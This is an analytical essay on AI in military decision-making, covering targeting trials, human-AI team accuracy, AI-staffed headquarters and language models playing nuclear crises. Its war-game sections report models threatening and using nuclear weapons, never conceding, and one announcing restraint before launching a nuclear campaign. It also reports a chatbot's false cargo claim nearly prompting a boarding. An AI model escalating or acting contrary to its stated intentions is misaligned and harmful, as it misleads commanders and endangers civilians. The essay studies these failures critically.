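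Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider this a greater danger than automation bias, although they base that view on theoretical argument, not the experiments. The law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to attack every one. Armies have often attacked fewer than the law allowed, partly because they couldn't find or strike them all. Software that removes this limit could bring much more destruction even if every strike were lawful. Under one remedy they discuss, an AI-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed number. Another would allow such strikes to harm civilians only when the target is especially valuable. Shereshevsky concedes that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

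It is unclear how much less destruction there would have been in Gaza without the software. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the government could not have carried out its intentions on that scale without AI. The article recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. This supports the idea that a shortage of targets was holding the army back. But Netanyahu reportedly answered "I don't care about targets" and ordered buildings brought down, which suggests he might have wanted heavy bombing with or without a target list.

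## The US Air Force trials of human-machine planning teams

In the Israeli experiments, participants approved or rejected strikes that an analyst or a program had already proposed. In trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has been testing software for an earlier stage, planning how to carry out an attack. In the third trial, 97 percent of the best program's plans were valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people wrote alone. The Air Force wants people and software to work as a team, but its published results don't show how good the team's final choices were.

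### The three trials of 2025

Most of the participants are battle managers, who direct aircraft in flight and decide which of them should handle each new problem. They spend about two weeks in Las Vegas with programmers, who watch them work, write software for one type of decision, and improve it as the battle managers test it in simulations.

In the first trial, in April 2025, four company teams and one Air Force team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The teams' software had to work out the possible and permissible responses to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. The battle managers handled one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software cut their average decision time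 to a seventh. It also dealt with more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid answers, with errors "on par" with human ones. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved, so these are the Air Force's own figures. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the battle managers used the software only in their second run.

The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that this is slow to do by hand because a single attack may need two aircraft carrying different weapons, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. The software gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with an explanation.

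Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and a person reading them all in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Battle managers can therefore consider only the first few options, so the accuracy of those matters much more than that of the rest. About 70 percent of one program's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent.

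Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. DefenseScoop quotes one figure, a 16-fold gain. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times faster per plan. By the same numbers, the software produced its complete set of plans 120 times faster than people produced theirs.

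Claude's figures don't include the time needed to check the plans, and he said some of the plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as not accounting for which sensor suits the weather. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans, generating and checking them would take just over 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three.

In the third trial, in September 2025, the software wrote whole courses of action for American, Canadian and British participants. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes.

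Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gives several reasons for caution about the 97 and 48 percent figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them an hour to solve them and kept them under pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

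The company with the best program had also reorganised the briefing's spreadsheets and translated its text into a form the program could use. Part of the software's advantage therefore came from human preparation, which a staff might not have time to repeat in a crisis. The comparison also sets the best of several programs against the participants as a whole. It would be fairer to compare the best program with the best crew, or the average program with the average crew.

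### Linking the programs together

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three kinds of decision into one sequence. One program suggested what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other units. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain recalls that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed five or six. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was still under way.

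Mistakes can accumulate when programs work in sequence. According to Ohlund, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. If software carried out all 13 steps and got each right 97 percent of the time, and errors at each step were independent, about 67 percent of the plans would be free of mistakes. People could check the output between steps, but this would use up some of the time saved.

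The next trial, in July 2026, included rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems for which "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are more realistic, but they make valid plans harder to count, and the release does not give a count.

### Missing evidence about the team

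Whether an attack is tactically sound is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target. Henley doesn't state in the releases who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Judges who knew might have been more lenient towards one side.

Programmers also adjusted their software in the same setting the Air Force then used to test it. A program that did well there might do worse in another region, with other aircraft and an unedited briefing. Staff simulated weather only crudely, by announcing effects such as a closed airfield. The third trial may therefore have rarely tested the kind of mistake that Claude described after the second.

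The published results also leave out how often battle managers rejected the software's proposals and how often they were right to. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the third trial as a sceptic, described some plans as "about 80% solutions" and said this increased their trust in the software. That makes sense if battle managers can find and fix the other 20 percent. Henley reports that trust rose steadily during the trial but gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether it rose most for the most accurate programs.

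Extra options improve a decision only if one of them is better than the plan people would otherwise have chosen and someone recognises that it is. A sergeant told DefenseScoop that the second trial had drawn attention to satellites and ships as alternatives to the usual aircraft, but admitted lacking the training to make full use of them. The most useful proposals may be the hardest to check, as with mosaic warfare.

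The general who makes the decision may see even less. Ohlund points out that a battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace and has to "package the options for the general". The general would choose from a short list that software had ranked and a junior officer had cut down. To find out whether the software leads to better decisions, the Air Force could ask independent experts to score the plans that crews chose with and without its help. The test could also include some deliberately flawed proposals.

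### How a team can do worse than its better member

Suppose an officer and a program each choose a weapon for 100 targets. The program is right 90 times and the officer, working alone, 80 times. How well they could do together depends on whether they make mistakes on the same targets. In the first column below they never do, and in the second the officer chooses the same wrong weapon as the program for all ten targets the program gets wrong.

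| | Mistakes on different targets | Program's mistakes all shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 80 |
| Only the program right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Team's score if the officer always picks the right answer when they disagree | 100 | 90 |
| Team's score if the officer picks at random when they disagree | 85 | 85 |

In the first column, the team could be right about every target, but only if the officer knows when to overrule the program. The officer and the program disagree about 30 targets, and the officer has to pick the right answer for more than 20 of them for the team to beat the program alone. In the second column, the team can't beat the program however well the officer chooses, because the officer is also wrong about the ten targets that the program gets wrong.

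An officer who picks at random brings the team's score to 85 in both cases, five points above the officer alone and five below the program alone. A trial that compared only unassisted officers with assisted ones would count this as a success, even though the program would have scored higher without the officer. Researchers therefore need to measure the officers, the program and the team separately.

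The gap in the third DASH trial was much wider. Suppose a program gave valid answers to 970 of 1,000 problems and an officer to 480, and their mistakes were unrelated. The officer would be right on about 14 of the problems the program got wrong, and the program would be right on about 504 of those the officer got wrong. An officer who corrected all 14 mistakes would still make the team worse than the program alone by wrongly overruling it in 15 of the 504 cases, or about 3 percent. Officers would probably do better than this example suggests, since it can be easier to spot a flaw in a finished plan than to write a good one in 19 minutes.

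Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that such losses are common. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most from before chatbots were widespread. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. Teams also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something.

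This suggests that a crew may benefit from drafting plans with software but lose some of that benefit when choosing between them. However, the finding is an average over very different tasks, and few of the experiments involved creating anything. People also chose badly in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where most of their overrides rejected correct advice.

An air force might still accept a slightly worse result to keep a person responsible for each attack. But it should know how much accuracy it is giving up, and the DASH results don't provide that figure.

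### Blame between two AI advisers

People can learn when to overrule a program only if they find out which advice was bad. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. The 26 participants whose results they analysed each commanded a force with five aircraft and had to protect their own aircraft carrier while attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Each adviser saw only its own part of the battle.

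A game lasted up to seven minutes. The commander made a decision each minute and had 30 seconds to make it. An aircraft could operate for at most two minutes after launch and could not be used again, so an early mistake might cause harm much later. For example, a commander might follow the attack adviser and send out four aircraft in the first minute. When enemy aircraft arrived in the fourth minute, the defence adviser might recommend sending three, but only one would be left. The commander might then blame the defence adviser, although the early attack had caused the shortage.

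Parakh and Feigh found that participants often failed to identify which decisions had caused a bad result and tended to blame one of the advisers. Participants changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but the changes often had little to do with the real cause. Experience can therefore make people more confident about which adviser to distrust without making their judgment more accurate.

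The experiment was small, and its participants were video game players aged 18 to 39, not officers. The researchers also used poorly trained advisers only in the easiest games, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of the game's difficulty. But participants had only two advisers, and each game lasted minutes. A staff following several programs through a campaign would find it much harder to trace a failure to its source.

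The Air Force's linked programs could create the same problem. In the May 2026 trial, all the companies' programs shared one interface that looked the same whichever program was running. This makes the system easier to use, but if a plan fails, a battle manager may not be able to tell whether the error came from the program that chose the weapon or the one that arranged the support. The Air Force could help by recording what each program recommended and what the battle manager changed.

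### Pfaff's argument for fit

By measuring the share of valid plans, the Air Force treated trust mainly as a question of reliability. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Anthony Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College argues that this is the wrong standard for much of what commanders want from AI. Pfaff accepts it for software that identifies vehicles, because somebody can check the answer and retrain the program. But nobody can know in advance whether a plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions is right. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, since a plan that fails may have been the best one available and one that succeeds may have rested on faulty reasoning.

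Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data can help to find, while a mystery has none. Locating an enemy column is a puzzle, but predicting whether its commander would accept a ceasefire is closer to a mystery, as is deciding whether to escalate a war.

For mysteries, Pfaff would judge the whole system of people, software and procedures by how well it fits the situation in which it has to work. He divides fit into three parts:

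- *Representational fit* is whether the system finds the relevant information and presents it clearly, without overloading anyone.
- *Inferential fit* is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that take account of the context.
- *Output and adaptive fit* is whether those explanations lead to suitable and timely decisions, and whether the system changes its view when events contradict it.

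If an enemy column stopped outside a town, a well-fitting system would show that the latest pictures were six hours old and offer at least two explanations, such as a planned attack and a fuel shortage. If a patrol then found empty fuel trucks, the staff would revise both the explanation and the plan. Pfaff wants staffs to make such assessments in every decision cycle, so that they notice when their understanding of the situation starts to diverge from events.

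He also relies on an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is true only if attention falls faster than the number of mistakes. If a program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and people catch 80, 20 get through. A better program that makes ten mistakes in the same number of recommendations is still safer, even if people catch none of them. The argument is stronger when one of the missed mistakes could be catastrophic, or when people lose the skills they would need if the software stopped working.

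Fit is also much harder to measure than reliability. Pfaff proposes no score or minimum standard, so a company's claim that its product fits a headquarters well would be hard to disprove. Even when the choice between plans is a mystery, many parts of a plan are puzzles that testers can check, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapons suit the targets and the sensors work in the rain. A program that often gets these wrong shouldn't pass just because its users adapt well.

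Pfaff's approach depends heavily on learning from feedback, which Parakh and Feigh's participants did badly. A staff that responds to every failure by distrusting the wrong program is adapting, but its decisions may get worse. Pfaff compares trust in a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which only have to be good enough for it to catch the prey it needs to survive. The comparison fits a commander who can recover from a poor plan better than it fits an air strike, where the people who die when the system is wrong are often not the ones using it.

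His proposal is most useful as an addition to reliability tests. The DASH trials could give crews an initial picture that later information contradicts, then measure how long they take to abandon a plan built on it. This would measure adaptive fit numerically, even for problems with no perfect answer.

### Training and permissions for AI agents

By September 2026 the discussion had moved on to AI agents, programs that take a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions at each one. That month, Patrick Tucker of Defense One reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that commanders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions before they were comfortable with agents.

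The Air Force has begun with general training. Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the service's most senior enlisted leader announced a programme to give every airman a basic knowledge of AI. Stassis's *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) describes a RAND study which proposed that personnel build their skills through a series of certificates. Such courses can teach people what automation bias is, but they can't teach a battle manager where a particular program tends to fail. The DASH participants learned some of this by sitting beside the programmers, which later users won't be able to do.

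Some of the pressure for more trust comes from companies that sell weapons. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, discussed defence against drone swarms, which may leave only seconds to respond. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he expects humans to be in the loop at first, and eventually to start the process and then stay out of it. The need to react within seconds is a good reason to automate some defences, but it doesn't justify giving the same freedom to an agent that has an hour to plan an air strike.

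Permissions set out what an agent may do without human approval. The Air Force could allow an agent to read reports and draft plans but require approval before it redirects a tanker aircraft or assigns a weapon. These limits don't weaken over a long shift, as a person's attention does. But if they are too tight, people will face a stream of requests. An agent that requested 200 approvals in an eight-hour shift would leave the battle manager less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other work to do. The Air Force could relax the limits for one type of action at a time, after testing how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them its operators catch.

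## War games with AI staffs and AI advisers

The Air Force trials tested software on planning tasks whose answers people could at least partly check. Strategic advice is harder to check, partly because the enemy adapts. Researchers have therefore turned to war games in which AI agents staff a headquarters, advise a team of people or play national leaders.

In the newest games, language models often threaten to use nuclear weapons, and many give a different answer when researchers repeat the question. These experiments measure what the models choose, but few also measure how a commander uses their advice.

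### Three staffs built around AI agents

Most military staffs have separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and supply, a structure that dates from Napoleon's time. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that this structure is too slow and compare three replacements.

The *Networked Staff* keeps the staff sections but makes them smaller and gives each one an AI agent. The intelligence agent drafts the enemy's likely moves and passes them to the agent for artillery and missiles, which picks areas to target and checks them against the ammunition in stock. People review what the agents produce, which slows the staff down. The design fails if the enemy cuts the links between agents.

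In the *Relational Staff*, several clusters of agents each write a complete plan within seconds, and a person, probably the commander, chooses one. One cluster might plan to defend an area and wear the attacker down, while another plans an early strike. This design depends heavily on the few people trained to choose between plans, and Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that an enemy might try to kill or blackmail them.

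The *Adaptive Staff* follows a continuous cycle of planning, acting and assessing. A small human staff works with planning agents, while other agents test each draft plan against supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's likely routes, and send back corrections. The constant revision can delay action, and false data planted by an enemy could spread through the cycle.

The researchers tested each design against three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a wave of strikes on command posts and other key targets, and a landing.

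| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff scored highest against the blockade and the strikes, and the Relational Staff scored highest against the landing, where Jensen and Strohmeyer think human judgement helps to coordinate many kinds of forces. But the Adaptive Staff's overall average doesn't match its averages for the three campaigns. Each design received 90 scores, and if 30 came from each campaign, the Adaptive Staff's overall average should be 4.23. If the error is in its landing score, it averaged about 4.70 there and scored highest in all three campaigns.

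A bigger problem is that no officers staffed any of these headquarters. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini described how each design would cope and then scored it, and three workshops of about ten officers discussed the answers. The differences between the designs' scores were statistically significant, but that shows only that the chatbots consistently rated one description above another. Some favourable answers assumed that communications would survive the attack. The researchers report that small staffs produced workable options faster than traditional ones, but they didn't time either kind.

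Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and mainly want the Pentagon to run real experiments. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan software the team used.

### What happened when Army officers used the software

In *AI Command and Staff*, an article in Military Strategy Magazine, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report on officers using Donovan. Their evidence comes from two Army exercises in July 2025. The article opens with a fictional scene in which an exhausted officer has 60 seconds to authorise fire on drones that an AI has identified as hostile.

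In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, instructors at first discouraged one team from using the software. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked the software for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one player deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This is an example of automation bias in a staff, but they give no results for a team that planned without AI.

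In an exercise on 1 July, students training as Army strategists proposed a far less aggressive response to a Chinese cyber-attack than the software had first recommended. Neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered a serious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The example doesn't support so broad a claim, because people have written a great deal about China and Taiwan, and the students missed the connection too. Nobody reported asking the software what the proposals had left out.

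Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. It also concerns GPT-4o, the model Donovan ran on, which is well behind the models of late 2026. Better software might not end the player's deference.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

The most detailed comparison of language models with national security experts is dated. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a war game with 214 experts in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game. In the game, Chinese militia boats confront a US carrier group near Taiwan, and each team recommends rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, the teams plan a response after the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties.

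Teams could choose from 21 actions across the two moves. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's attitude, which gave eight versions of the game. They simulated ten teams in each version, or 80 games per set-up. To measure aggressiveness, they subtracted the number of de-escalatory actions a team chose from the number of aggressive ones.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets.

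The set-up affected the results considerably. Longer simulated discussions between team members made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts and tended to push GPT-4o above them. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Some later accounts of this study therefore oversimplify when they say that language models were more aggressive than people.

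The simulated teams were also poor substitutes for a staff. Their members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. A commander consults a staff partly to hear objections, so a model that simulates six advisers who agree is little more useful than one that writes a single recommendation.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

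In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, whom Lushenko cited on the strategic limits of "warbots", had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

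The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models were given only descriptions in words. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only the affected side was told.

| Share of games in which a model reached at least this level | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
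|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

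The rules probably encouraged some of this escalation. Each game had a winner, and a leader who used nuclear weapons on the last turn did not have to govern afterwards. Payne also gave one side a leader inclined to take risks. People might have escalated under these rules too, but the games had no human players.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing AI advice. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a government should do in 76 crises. The options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers, including those to 75 further scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

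Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about crises. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Across models, the rate averaged 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

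These results are closer to Payne's than they look. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The remaining gap may exist because the models in Payne's games faced an opponent who struck back. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

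The wording of a scenario can also affect how often models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland and reports that their escalation rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent when the scenario emphasised coercion. In the nuclear benchmark, sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. League and Dawson ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) they argue that nobody yet knows what causes such behaviour. It could come from the models' initial training text, later training, or the games themselves.

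### From a model's choice to a commander's decision

These figures do not measure the probability that an AI adviser would start a war, because a person would have to ask for the advice, accept it and give the order. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that simulated players can help to explore theories of conflict but cannot replace experiments on people.

Simulated choices can still show that an adviser is unreliable. In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers could ask the same program the same question and bring the general opposite advice. Asking several times would expose this with little effort. But a consistent adviser isn't necessarily safe. Gemini gave the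 most consistent answers about crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Evidence on how people respond to AI advice is limited and mixed. The War College player deferred to a bad plan. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) describes a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan and found that leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to question them.

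Advice can also influence a commander who rejects it. If a program suggests a nuclear threat, a missile strike and a naval patrol, the missile strike may look like the moderate choice, though it would have looked extreme beside two diplomatic options. To measure this, researchers could give AI-written options to some expert teams but not others, then compare the plans the teams choose.

### Plans too original to check

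A commander can reject an obviously bad plan, but a plan that only looks bad is harder to judge, and Hill and Blair use an example from the American Civil War to explain why. In 1863, General Ulysses Grant decided to leave his supply lines behind and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell.

Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans like Grant's. They argue that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it. The commander must then either act on a plan that makes no sense to them or reject it and risk losing to an enemy that trusts its own AI. An explanation may not help, because the software can produce a plausible one that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

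Vicksburg makes the case for trust look stronger than it is, because we know the campaign succeeded. A commander has to choose a plan before knowing whether it will work. In September 1944 the Allies tried another bold plan, using airborne troops to seize a chain of Dutch bridges, and it failed at Arnhem.

Suppose an enemy fleet is blockading an island. An AI adviser tells the commander to withdraw the defending ships 1,000 kilometres and leave the main port open. It predicts that the enemy will rush in to hold the port, use up its fuel and missiles defending it, and accept a ceasefire within a month. The staff can check the distances, fuel and missile ranges, but not whether the enemy's leaders will stop at the port or be encouraged by the withdrawal to seize the whole island.

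One answer is to rely on the adviser's track record. Sherman obeyed partly because he knew Grant, and an AI could earn similar trust by winning war games. A track record is a good guide in the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but that proved decisive. But AlphaGo had practised the same game it was playing, while an adviser on the blockade would have practised in war games built on somebody's assumptions about the enemy.

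The problem gets worse if language models also run the practice games. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the models' words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. An adviser could become very good at winning in a fictional world. A short run of wins is also weak evidence, since a system that won 20 games out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Matlin argues that such games should not inform real plans without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument for safety that others can check. For now he would use open-ended games to look for an adviser's faults, which depends much less on the games being realistic.

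Hill and Blair prefer to compare rival models. Artillery crews fire only when two independent calculations agree, and they would similarly pass a plan to the commander when several independently built AIs reach compatible answers. If the answers conflict, a human would investigate. The comparison with artillery is weak, because gunners know the physics and can see where the first shell lands. Requiring agreement also tends to filter out original plans. If the withdrawal is brilliant but each of three independent models has only a 20 percent chance of proposing it, all three will propose it less than 1 percent of the time. When only one or two do, the plan goes back to a commander who still can't tell whether it is any good.

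It would be better to have the rival models look for flaws in a finished plan, which they need not have produced themselves. Even then, their errors need to be independent. If each of three models has a 20 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw and their errors are unrelated, all three miss it in fewer than one case in a hundred. If they learned the same mistaken view of the enemy from the same books, all three could miss it in one case in five.

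*Checking assumptions* seems more promising for the blockade. The staff needs to know only what must be true for the withdrawal to work, not how the software arrived at it. The enemy must be short of fuel, want the port more than the island, and be unable to resupply quickly. Intelligence officers can investigate each assumption separately and agree in advance on warning signs. If landing craft start loading troops in the first week, for example, the prediction about the enemy's aims is probably wrong. Strategic decisions often leave time for these checks, so Hill and Blair's concern that machine-speed war leaves none is less persuasive here than in missile defence. The check on the enemy's intentions will remain the weakest, because an opponent who expects it can fake the evidence.

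The commander can also put *limits on irreversible steps*. The fleet might withdraw 200 kilometres at first and keep enough ships close by to return if the warning signs appear. A rule could require the government's approval before the fleet leaves the port undefended. However, caution can ruin a plan that depends on surprise or full commitment. Grant, for example, could hardly have cut his supply line only partly. But for nuclear threats, which models readily chose in the games, the possible harm is great enough to justify losing some good plans.

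### Whether machines can judge strategy

People who doubt that AI should advise on strategy often argue that it inherently lacks judgement. Wilcox and Metcalf say that generative AI predicts from past patterns, while command requires a person to form an explanation of something new. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. They add that good commanders know their troops' morale through an emotional bond that software can't copy. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could imitate a human opponent's decisions in a war game would not capture how weird people are.

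Hill and Blair take nearly the opposite view. Programs that train by playing against themselves have found strategies in Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II that no human had taught them, so learning from data or simulation doesn't confine a machine to old ideas. They expect advanced AI to outperform human strategists in some complex areas.

The sceptics' strongest claim, that machines can't produce anything new, no longer looks tenable. Payne's models also did things that people usually call judgement. They built trust and then exploited it, considered how an opponent saw them, and often predicted its next move well. But winning at Go doesn't settle the question for war, where the rules are uncertain and nobody can replay a conflict a million times. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) found that people still beat language models at a simpler contest, Colonel Blotto, a game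 of dividing forces between battlefields that RAND used to study mosaic warfare.

Payne's games also show how an adaptive enemy can defeat a good forecaster. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, which an accident escalated into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had noticed that GPT-5.2's actions did not match its threats, and predicted a conventional attack. Human leaders have made the same kind of mistake, so this does not prove that machines lack judgement. But a commander may learn little about an adviser's next forecast from its accuracy over the previous 18 turns.

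Stronger models may well make such mistakes less often, and contests against people would help test this. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) mentions a Marine Corps tournament that pitted humans against AI. Better predictions of the enemy would still leave part of the decision open. Even if an adviser could prove that giving up the port would end the blockade within a month and save 2,000 sailors, somebody would have to decide whether that was worth a month of occupation for the people who live there, and that choice belongs to their government.

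## Two errors in the 2026 war with Iran: the Minab school and the Chinese ship

The planning trials and war games used invented crises. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and US forces used AI to help choose and rank real targets. Two American errors in that war have since become public. A missile hit a primary school that an old intelligence record listed as part of a naval base, and a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led to an armed boarding.

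Published accounts mostly attribute the school strike to outdated data and commanders in a hurry, and it is still unclear how much the software contributed. In the ship case, AI itself produced the false claim, and officials discovered the mistake when aircraft were already in the air.

### From sensor data to an approved target

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, was the central software in the American campaign. The data analytics company Palantir built it under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. According to Air Force Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance during planning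 for the Iran campaign. After a strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Part of the system ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Trump administration was already replacing Claude with rival models because Anthropic had refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

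Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026). Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM) and ran the campaign, said that AI turned hours or days of work into seconds but that humans would always make the final decisions.

Besides Maven, targets can come from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps a separate database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A building can therefore get onto a strike list because software detected it in recent images or because an analyst entered it in the database years ago.

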